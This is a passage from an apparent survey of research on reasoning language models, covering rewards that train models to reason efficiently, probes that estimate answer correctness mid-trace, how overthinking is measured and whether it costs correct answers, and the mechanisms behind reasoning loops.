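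### Training the value of computation into a model

Instead of estimating the terms of the formula during a trace, a developer can train a model on a reward that resembles it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made the most direct attempt. They score a reasoning trace *z* for a question *x* whose correct answer is *y* as

reward = log P(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − γ × length of *z*

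The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, compared with answering immediately. The last term penalizes every token, with γ set to 0.1.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 without reasoning, and writes four traces:

| Trace | Length in tokens | Probability of correct answer | Gain | Cost | Reward |
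|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 3.0 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 3.5 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.90 | 2.89 | 4.0 | −1.11 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 6.0 | −3.06 |

The average reward is −1.60. The method keeps traces 1 and 3, whose rewards are above average, and discards the others, including the one that made the correct answer most probable. The penalty per token strongly favors short traces, since ten more tokens raise the reward only if they make the correct answer more than 2.7 times as probable.

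The training loop ran for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote four traces per question, and the researchers ranked them by reward and fine-tuned the original model on the ones they kept. The questions came from four sets covering school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction. The models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, were ordinary pretrained language models rather than reasoning models in the current sense, so the researchers had to include worked examples in the prompt to produce the first traces.

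De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own traces that reached the correct answer, regardless of length. The table gives their rescaled accuracies, which are useful for comparing methods but aren't the raw shares of correct answers. The unfamiliar questions come from MMLU-CF, a broad multiple-choice test not used in training.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, Rational Metareasoning | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, Rational Metareasoning |
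|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, four training subjects | 47.4 | 50.1 | 223 | 171 |
| 8B, four training subjects | 61.9 | 63.5 | 215 | 146 |
| 3B, unfamiliar questions | 27.0 | 29.5 | 151 | 96 |
| 8B, unfamiliar questions | 40.2 | 36.4 | 154 | 111 |

The savings are clear, at 23% to 36% of tokens. The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, including the nearly four-point drop for the larger model on unfamiliar questions.

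It is less clear whether the models learned to judge when reasoning is worthwhile. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could already answer it without reasoning. After their training, the 3B model's traces were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the 8B model, the figure was 36% under both methods. Its traces became shorter on both easy and hard questions, but in relative terms it was no more selective than under STaR.

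The reward scores a whole trace after it is finished, whereas in the theory the value of computation applies to the next step, before its result is known. If the answer was settled after 40 tokens of a 100-token trace, the reward penalizes the other 60 but doesn't show where the useful part ended. Training can detect this only if one of the other traces happens to be shorter. The reward also uses the known answer, while the reasoner in the theory has to average over results it can't foresee. The finished model has no answer key, and nothing in the training requires it to estimate *S* or *F*. It may have learned only what length suits each kind of question. That would still count as success under Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which depends on a program's average results and not on how it decides.

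As with any flat length penalty, every token is penalized equally, and a user in a hurry can't increase the penalty without retraining the model. Because the gain is logarithmic, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 is rewarded as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, although the first change increases accuracy by 0.009 and the second by 0.9.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that Rational Metareasoning improves a model's existing reasoning without adding a new component to monitor it. They contrast it with models of human memory in which a "feeling of knowing" continuously signals whether a search is likely to succeed, so people can abandon hopeless searches early. Most later work on language models has looked for a similar signal.

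### Estimating the two accuracies during a trace

The evidence is strongest for stop-now accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces from six open-weight reasoning models into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer. For each model, they trained a probe to predict from the activations at the end of a chunk whether that answer was correct. On problems like those used in training, the probes' predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by 0.01 to 0.14 on average. The probes also worked partway through a chunk, before the model had written the answer, though less accurately.

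The probes transferred poorly to unfamiliar material. With one 8B model, a probe trained on grade-school arithmetic scored 0.82 at separating right from wrong answers on that material, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. On hard competition problems, a probe trained on easier mathematics still ranked answers fairly well, at 0.76, but its probabilities were off by 0.28 on average, an error large enough to make the sign of *F* − *S* meaningless.

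A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from it. Zhang and colleagues could stop traces once the probe was confident and save up to 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy, so the models kept reasoning after their activations indicated a correct answer. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary sampling hides a model's ability to tell when to stop. They replaced it with a search that keeps the four partial traces with the highest average token probability. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7B model then got 92% right with about 2,200 thinking tokens, against 84% with about 3,100 under ordinary sampling. This shows that the model gives high probability to some short, good traces. But the search chooses among alternative traces, and a trace can be probable without being correct, so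 "know" seems too strong.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can predict final correctness from the first few tokens of a trace, even after controlling for problem difficulty. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) prompts a model, mid-trace, for the percentage chance that its conclusion will pass a strict check. Both concern only finishing accuracy, *F*, but *LYNX* (2025) trains its probe on what happens when the model has to answer at a given point, which is much closer to *S*.

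Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) add the cost term in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*. They train a model to forecast, at every token, both its final score and how many tokens remain. The forecast is stored in vocabulary slots that ordinary text doesn't use, so it requires no extra run of the model. Both numbers matter because an unpromising trace may be worth finishing if it is nearly done. At the start of a problem, the forecasts of three small models differed from the actual spread of outcomes by 0.45 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Manvi and colleagues consider this relatively close, but it means that nearly half the probability was in the wrong place. At the end of the trace, the models classified their answers as right or wrong with 82% to 88% accuracy. Manvi and colleagues give no such figures for the middle of the trace, where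 a model would have to decide whether to stop. Their method also has no term for *S*. It runs several traces side by side, and when it plans to abandon one, it counts the reward as lost without checking what answer that trace would give at that point.

*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to supplying the whole formula. It attaches a small forecaster to a frozen reasoning model to predict the model's accuracy after 0, 512, 1,024 and so on up to 8,192 more thinking tokens. The value at zero is the predicted accuracy if the model stops now, and the rest of the curve can show accuracy peaking before the end. Forecasts on four mathematics benchmarks improved as the traces progressed. The forecaster sometimes overestimated the benefit of more thinking, and so let traces continue without benefit.

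Their stopping rule assigns a higher value to further thinking than *F* − *S* does. It values another *t* tokens at ψ(1 − *R*) − λ*t*, where ψ is the forecast accuracy and *R* is the value of the best answer so far. If both are 0.6, more thinking brings no improvement, yet the rule values it at 0.24 before subtracting λ*t*, because it assumes one can return to the old answer whenever the new one is worse. That assumption is reasonable when something can check the answers, but not for a single trace without a checker.

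A model may be able to stop at the right point without judging whether its answer is correct. If the answer is certain not to change, *F* equals *S* whether the answer is right or wrong, and every further token is wasted. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. For two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the probes could often predict the choice from the beginning of the trace on questions that mainly require recall. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Probes trained on the recall questions also worked on the science questions almost as well as they would have with further training, which is encouraging given how badly the correctness probes transferred.

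Even good estimates of *S* and *F* may not be good enough, because the decision depends on the difference between them. If each is off by up to 0.05, the difference can be off by 0.10. In ordinary traces, continuing seldom loses a correct answer, so the expected loss at most points is smaller than 0.10. Errors of this size matter less when the question is whether to save thousands of tokens on an answer that has stopped changing. Even then, a learned stopping rule may not help. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared one with a single fixed token budget on four models and five benchmarks, and neither was better throughout.

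## How much do reasoning models overthink, and does it cost them correct answers?

Reasoning models can waste tokens without getting the answer wrong, as when a model writes a page of reasoning about two plus three and then answers five. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found redundant reasoning after an answer had already appeared, particularly on simple problems.

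A model that keeps thinking after reaching a right answer can also replace it with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this "harmful" overthinking, and they call overthinking that only wastes tokens "verbose". A good stopping rule would save time and money even if overthinking is mostly verbose, but if it is often harmful, the rule would also make models more accurate.

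### Tokens after the answer

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 963 questions to six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, for a total of 92,448 across the six models. The researchers cut every trace about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut, which shows how accuracy changes along a single trace.

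A trace's overthinking ratio is the share of its thinking tokens that come after accuracy first reaches its peak. Its accuracy degradation is the peak accuracy minus the final accuracy. If an 8,000-token trace first reaches its peak accuracy of 90% at 3,000 tokens and ends at 80%, its overthinking ratio is 5,000/8,000, or 62.5%, and its accuracy degradation is 10 percentage points.

| Questions | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation, in points |
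|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 |

The models wasted the largest share of their tokens on MATH-500, where they lost the least accuracy. So a model that generates many useless tokens at the end of its reasoning isn't necessarily making its answers less accurate.

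If someone knew the best token budget for each question, a model could match the accuracy of full thinking with 35% of the usual thinking tokens. Knowing the best stopping point for each trace would reduce that to 14%.

Waste also depends on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports what share of the text in correct responses came after the right answer first appeared. The median was 92% on CogniLoad, a reasoning benchmark, and zero on grade-school arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles. This method doesn't force the model to answer early, so it misses cases where the model could have given the right answer before writing it down.

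The first right answer may not be the best place to stop, either. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, divide thinking into three stages. If thinking is cut off in the first stage, the model gives a short and often wrong answer. If it is cut off in the middle stage, the model makes up for the lost thinking by working through the problem in a longer answer. In the last stage, answers are short and accuracy is stable. Stopping in the middle stage therefore saves fewer tokens than Guan, Li and colleagues' figures suggest, because those figures count only thinking tokens.

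Their ratio also relies on hindsight. Suppose a model reaches an answer at 3,000 tokens and spends another 2,000 checking it. If the answer doesn't change, the ratio counts the whole check as overthinking. But a check with a real chance of finding an error can be worth doing even when it finds none, so the share of tokens a model should have skipped, given the information available at the time, is probably below 64%.

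### What perfect stopping could rescue

Researchers often use an oracle to estimate how many correct answers models lose by overthinking. The oracle is a hypothetical stopping rule that uses the correct answer to pick the best place to end each trace. No real rule can do this, so the oracle's accuracy is an upper limit on theirs.

*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stopping earlier would help Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model. The researchers inserted the end-of-thinking marker after every sentence of a trace and counted a question as solved if any of the resulting answers was right. With this oracle stopping rule, accuracy rose by 8 points on average across mathematics and tool-use tasks, and thinking tokens fell by 72%. On AIME, the rule corrected 61% of the model's failures.

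The oracle's ceiling differs greatly between studies, and so do the points where it may stop. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, let their oracle choose only from a preset list of token budgets. Caldarella and colleagues allowed a stop at every line break, and Zhou and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, allowed one every 512 tokens.

| Source | Model | Questions | Accuracy with full thinking | Accuracy with oracle |
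|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | mathematics and science | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Guan, Li and colleagues | average of six models | four benchmarks | 72.3% | about 81% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% |
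| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% |

In Zhou and colleagues' test, the oracle used 39% fewer tokens but gained only 1.8 points of accuracy on 110 traces and 2.5 points on 80. Each gain amounts to two traces changed from wrong to right. Alone, this would be weak evidence that the ceiling on accuracy gains is low, but their other experiments are considerably stronger.

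### Continuing from a right answer

An oracle uses only finished traces, but Zhou and colleagues also sampled new continuations. For every trace from the 1.5B model that gave a correct forced answer at any checkpoint up to 2,048 tokens, they had the model continue four times from the earliest such checkpoint. This gave 379 starting points, chosen without regard to how the original traces ended.

The continuations ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, so further thinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and at least two lost it at 13.

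The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In 12 cases the original trace had ended wrong, and only 47.9% of the new continuations from those points ended right, compared with 98.0% from the others. Zhou and colleagues then ran eight fresh traces on each of 367 problems. Of these traces, 100 (3.4%) were right at an early checkpoint and wrong at the end, and ten problems accounted for 40% of those losses. If every problem had carried the same risk, the losses would have occurred in about 89 problems, but they occurred in only 57.

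This suggests that harmful overthinking is a weakness on particular questions more than a general decay of reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues give examples from models that reason about images. In one, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation was that herring would increase. They had another model classify the errors in 4,842 harmful traces. Most were misreadings of the image or logical slips like the herring answer, and a small fraction were arithmetic mistakes.

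### The survivor effect

Many claims that long thinking is harmful rely on a graph of accuracy against tokens. At each token budget, the researcher forces an answer from every trace that is still running and plots the share of answers that are correct. The curve often rises and then falls, which looks as if models are changing correct answers to wrong ones.

Accuracy among the traces still running can fall without any answer changing. Suppose four traces are running at 2,000 tokens. A, B and C have the right answer and D has a wrong one, so accuracy is 75%. A and B finish before 3,000 tokens. C is still right and D is still wrong, but accuracy falls to 50% because two correct traces are no longer counted.

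Zhou and colleagues separate this survivor effect from real changes. Let M(*T*) be the accuracy at budget *T* among traces still running then. For a later budget *T*′,

M(*T*′) − M(*T*) = within-trace change + composition change

The within-trace change is the accuracy at *T*′ of the traces that last until *T*′, minus the accuracy of those same traces at *T*. The composition change is their accuracy at *T* minus the accuracy at *T* of all traces running at *T*. In the example, C and D have an accuracy of 50% at both budgets, so the within-trace change is zero and the composition change is 50 − 75 = −25 points. If D had corrected itself by *T*′, the within-trace change would have been +50 points and the curve would have risen by 25 points.

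In the 1.5B model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. This combined a within-trace gain of 8.5 points with a composition change of −16.8. In the 7B model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, combining a within-trace gain of 20.0 with a composition change of −24.4. The traces that kept running became more accurate even as the average fell. Zhou and colleagues found a positive within-trace change and a negative composition change in all six models they tested, including on OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the within-trace change was +7.9 points, but the uncertainty range included a small decline.

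A similar error arises when researchers sort traces by length and find that the long ones are less accurate. For the 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens across all traces, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended on their own. Most of the decline came from traces that reached the token limit before finishing, which filled the longest group.

The survivor effect may also explain a result from Caldarella and colleagues, who report that once a model has reached a right answer, the probability that it is still right falls to about 0.2 after roughly 100 more steps. Their image-reasoning models wrote fewer than 50 lines on average, so presumably only unusually long traces contributed to that figure, and those tend to come from questions the model finds hard.

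This kind of selection can't explain a fall in accuracy when researchers have a model think longer about a fixed set of questions and score every answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues reported such falls in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), on tasks that included simple counting problems with distracting details. More thinking can therefore lower accuracy in some settings. But they built the tasks to bring out this effect, so their results give little idea of how common it is in ordinary use.

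### Why the oracle estimates disagree

The number of stopping points is an obvious possible explanation, because an oracle needs only one right answer anywhere in the trace and each additional stopping point can only help it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 240 traces and found that 5 lost a right answer with checkpoints every 1,024 tokens, 5 with checkpoints every 512, and 7 every 256. In the 7B model, the count rose from 3 to 9 of 262 traces when the spacing went from 1,024 to 512. Spacing clearly matters, but it can't be the main explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues found a gain of 7 points for GPT-OSS-20B with only a preset list of budgets.

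Lucky answers seem to matter more. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random at two stopping points will be right at least once 75% of the time, and the oracle will count those questions as correct. Nguyen and colleagues tested an 8B model on two sets of factual questions, the larger of which has only two possible answers per question. The model scored 49.4% without thinking and 54.0% with full thinking. The oracle scored 73.0%, close to the 75% expected from two random guesses.

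Luck can also inflate results when the answer is hard to guess. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a working program at each of 30 points in a trace, so that thinking neither helps nor hurts. With 16 attempts at each point, the measured accuracies will vary around 50%, and the highest of the 30 will average about 75%. Noise alone will therefore produce a measured accuracy degradation of about 25 points.

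Guan, Li and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the number of answers at each point. The average degradation was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with 16. It was still falling at 16, so the true figure is probably lower. Luck matters less when the oracle has to choose one token budget for all 16 traces of a question, because it then relies on 256 answers for each option instead of 16. Its accuracy is then about 76%, compared with 72.3% for full thinking and 81% for an oracle that can pick a separate point in every trace. The gain over full thinking therefore shrinks from about 9 points to 4. Some of the difference between the two oracles may be real, since the best stopping point varies from trace to trace, but it would be unwise to treat all of it as recoverable.

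Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main cause. They found harmful overthinking in 24% of the free-form questions their models solved at some point, but in only 11% of the multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different questions and the free-form ones may be harder. Nguyen and colleagues tested for luck more directly. They picked random stopping points in each trace, sampled eight answers at each, and fitted the best curve that never falls. They then simulated how large the apparent drops would be if that curve were true and sampling noise were the only cause. Some of the real drops were larger than the simulated ones, so luck doesn't explain all of them.

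The measured loss from overthinking varies greatly with the benchmark. On MATH-500, two teams got similar results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although their methods differed in spacing, token limit and number of answers. Zhou and colleagues' oracle gained 2.5 points, and Guan, Li and colleagues measured a degradation of 2.8 points. On GPQA, the same model's degradation was 25.6 points. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Zhou and colleagues found that only 3.8% of traces lost an early right answer on OlympiadBench, where the 1.5B model solved less than half the problems. GPQA's multiple-choice format leaves more room for lucky answers, but science questions may also give a model more ways to reason its way to a wrong option.

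Differences between models are smaller, with average degradation in Guan, Li and colleagues' data ranging from 5.6 points for a 30B Qwen3 model to 13.4 for the 7B DeepSeek model. The very large AIME gain in the table comes from an exam with only 30 questions, so a few questions can change the result substantially.

Token limits have little direct effect on how often traces lose an early right answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of traces that hit it fell from 44% to 11%, and the share that lost an early right answer went from 2.5% to 3.3%. How researchers score unfinished traces matters more. An early version of the experiment didn't force an answer when a continuation reached the limit. Of the continuations from the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, only 16% counted as correct, and 76% ran out of tokens without answering.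 In a later version that forced an answer at the limit, 50% were correct. The two versions also had different token limits, but counting unfinished traces as wrong can clearly make a missing answer look like a lost one.

This evidence suggests that small models lose a few points on mathematics by overthinking. The larger estimates for science, programming and factual questions probably reflect both real losses and a good deal of luck. Nobody has yet repeated the test from the 379 points on those subjects.

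### Giving up too soon

A model can also drop a promising approach too early. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues used the term "underthinking" for models that keep switching between approaches without following any of them far enough. Making the models less likely to switch improved their accuracy on hard problems. A trace like this can be very long, so it would look like overthinking to an observer who considers only length, but cutting it short would make the problem worse.

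Zhou and colleagues used eight traces per problem to show how often the 1.5B model needed to think longer. The early checkpoints in the table go up to 2,048 tokens.

| Early checkpoints | Final answer | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | right | 1,989 | 67.7% |
| At least one right answer | wrong | 100 | 3.4% |
| No right answer | right | 249 | 8.5% |
| No right answer | wrong | 598 | 20.4% |

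About two and a half times as many traces found a right answer later as lost one they had early. The largest group of failures had no right answer at any early checkpoint. Some of those traces may have abandoned a good approach, and others may never have found one, but stopping at those checkpoints would not have rescued any of them. In Guan, Li and colleagues' study, models likewise averaged only 36% accuracy when they had to answer without any thinking, half their accuracy with full thinking.

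### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Zhou and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues ran their oracle test on a model with 4 billion. Guan, Li and colleagues provide the best comparison across sizes, because three of their models belong to the same family.

| Model | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation, in points |
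|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.8% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.6% | 8.9 |

The waste stays about the same as the models grow, while the loss of accuracy shrinks. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, show the same pattern. The shrinking loss may be partly due to how it is measured, since a model that is nearly always right leaves less room for chance peaks in accuracy. Wei and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, kept thinking after reaching a definite answer to competition problems.

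Larger models therefore probably waste tokens too, unless their developers have trained them not to, and probably lose fewer right answers on problems of this kind. But the leading models of late 2026 work on much harder problems, and they may have many more chances to go wrong in their traces. Their developers could repeat Zhou and colleagues' experiment on them, but outside researchers generally can't force a hosted model to answer early.

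## Why do reasoning models get stuck in loops?

A reasoning model stuck in a loop repeats the same text or steps without progress, often until it reaches its token limit without answering. In contrast, most traces that run past a settled answer end on their own. *AgentVQA* (2026) quotes a typical loop from GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model that reasons about images and video. Asked about shapes on a table, the model repeatedly wrote that the person places another triangle next to the circle and the triangle.

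Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if the same string of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. They chose this strict rule because a looser one, ten tokens repeated ten times, mostly added false positives, such as solutions that reuse a long algebraic expression. The strict rule misses loops in which the wording keeps changing.

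They describe two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. One problem pairs the letters A to L at random into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and asks how likely it is that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then explained several times how a pair becomes a word, restated the question several times, and finally kept repeating that "the word is the two letters in order" without getting further.

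The other problem is to find how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. The model noted the contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule and made the same mistake five more times, though it was doing real work in every round.

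### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open-weight reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They collected 20 responses per problem at each temperature, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. All nine models looped under greedy decoding (temperature zero), and they looped less often as the temperature rose.

| Model | Responses that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
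| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Two Phi-4 reasoning models from Microsoft did not loop more on hard problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck on lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

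The OpenThinker3 models learned by distillation, which trains a small "student" model on traces written by a larger "teacher", here QwQ-32B. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, but the smaller student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that looping comes largely from errors in what the student learned. The comparison supports this well for distilled models. It is less informative about models that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, although a light round of reinforcement learning left Phi-4-reasoning's looping rate almost unchanged.

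*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) distinguishes numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. It introduces 700 problems designed to cause loops, including square roots to hundreds of decimal places, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. Numerical loops affected every kind of model. Statement loops were mostly confined to reasoning models. The open-weight reasoning models produced them on 4% to 45% of the problems, and ordinary instruction-following models on less than 3%.

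Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan et al.'s figures for two model families suggest an explanation.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
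| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops are rarer in larger models in both families, as they were on the AIME problems. In the Qwen3 models, numerical loops become more common with size and cancel out the improvement. The families also differ so much that a comparison across all models would hide the effect of size within each family.

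The leading hosted models of 2025 looped less. On the same problems with thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped 5.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 looped 4.7% of the time, nearly always on digits. Neither looped on AIME 2025. Customers see at most a summary of these models' reasoning, so some loops in the hidden traces may have gone uncounted.

### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors turn into loops. One starts with a step that the student can't learn properly. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. Restating is easy to imitate because it only requires copying. The correct step depends on the details of the problem. Suppose also that the student can't tell it apart from four other steps that would be correct in similar problems.

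Training pushes the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. Each of the five steps is correct equally often, so the student does best by dividing the 0.70 evenly, giving each step 0.14. The restatement keeps its full 0.30, so greedy decoding picks it, even though the student has correctly learned that moving on is more likely than restating. After restating the fact, the model is in nearly the same position as before, so it restates the fact again.

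In general, if the teacher takes the easy action with probability *p* and the student can't tell *n* hard ones apart, the student gives each hard action probability (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, two indistinguishable steps get 0.35 each, which is more than the restatement's 0.3, but three get only 0.23 each. Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion. The name is a little misleading, because the model doesn't weigh risk or estimate whether more thinking is worthwhile.

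The trace about letter pairs fits this account. Pipis and colleagues cut it just before the final loop and let both models continue with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five continuations and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check them for the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one such idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's. This is only one trace, but it shows that the student assigned very little probability to the steps that would have advanced the solution.

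To test the mechanism under controlled conditions, they built a puzzle on a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a hub with five spokes, one of which leads to the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each move goes one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice of spoke is hard, because every other node has just one way forward.

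They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, from scratch on these walks. When the spokes were four steps long, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.5% of the puzzles, although picking a spoke at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the spokes were two steps long, the model learned to choose correctly, and the loops almost disappeared.

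### The same mistake every time

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks pick a spoke at random, follow it to the end and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each spoke a probability of 0.20, but a real one is slightly off, giving perhaps 0.22 to one spoke and 0.19 to another. Greedy decoding then always picks the most likely spoke, however small its lead.

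The model's errors persisted from one visit to the next. On consecutive visits to the hub, the trained model ranked the same spoke highest 80% of the time, whereas unrelated errors would produce a match about 20% of the time. If the errors had changed between visits, the model would have tried different spokes and soon found the goal. Instead, it went down its favourite spoke nearly 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of the puzzles.

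The bias was at least partly built into the model's predictions and did not come only from copying its last choice. The spoke it ranked second also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option. Similarly, the trace about divisibility by 22 kept returning to one decision point and making the same wrong choice.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) models reasoning as a search in which each rejection of a step makes that step less likely on later attempts. The paper proves that such a search can need exponentially fewer attempts than independent guessing, provided the model can locate its earliest mistake and doesn't resume from steps it has already rejected. Real models often do resume from rejected steps. A 1.5B DeepSeek model returned to one in 83% of its failed AIME 2025 traces under greedy decoding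 and 48% under ordinary sampling. For a 14B model, the figures were 44% and 28%. These returns may not have caused the failures, since a problem that is too hard for a model could lead to both.

### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a model has repeated itself a few times, it becomes more likely to keep repeating. Pipis and colleagues show that very little repetitive training data can produce this effect. In the version of the puzzle with a hard choice of spoke, they replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the hub.

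The effect follows from Bayes' rule. An ordinary walk returns from the hub to the start with probability 0.3, so it does this six times in a row with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. That is less than the 0.001 share of walks that always loop, so after six returns the walk is slightly more likely than not to be a looping one. A perfect learner's probability of returning again would rise from 0.30 at the start to 0.33 after three returns, 0.71 after six and 0.99 after nine. In the experiment, the trained model's probability of returning also rose towards 1. Text on the internet contains plenty of repetition, so ordinary pretraining could easily have the same effect.

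When a language model predicts a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much it draws on that token. Duan and colleagues found that when the models they studied were looping, most of the attention went to the very beginning of the text and the most recent 128 tokens or so. After a few repetitions, those recent tokens are almost all copies of the same sentence, which makes another copy more likely.

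The researchers also found that the meaning starts to repeat before the words do. They sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups according to the model's activations. Before any sentence recurred word for word, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups. In this phase, unusually many sentences began with words like "But" and "Wait", as the model rejected one attempt and started another that was much the same. Numerical loops, by contrast, typically begin when a calculation produces a long run of repeating digits, such as zeros.

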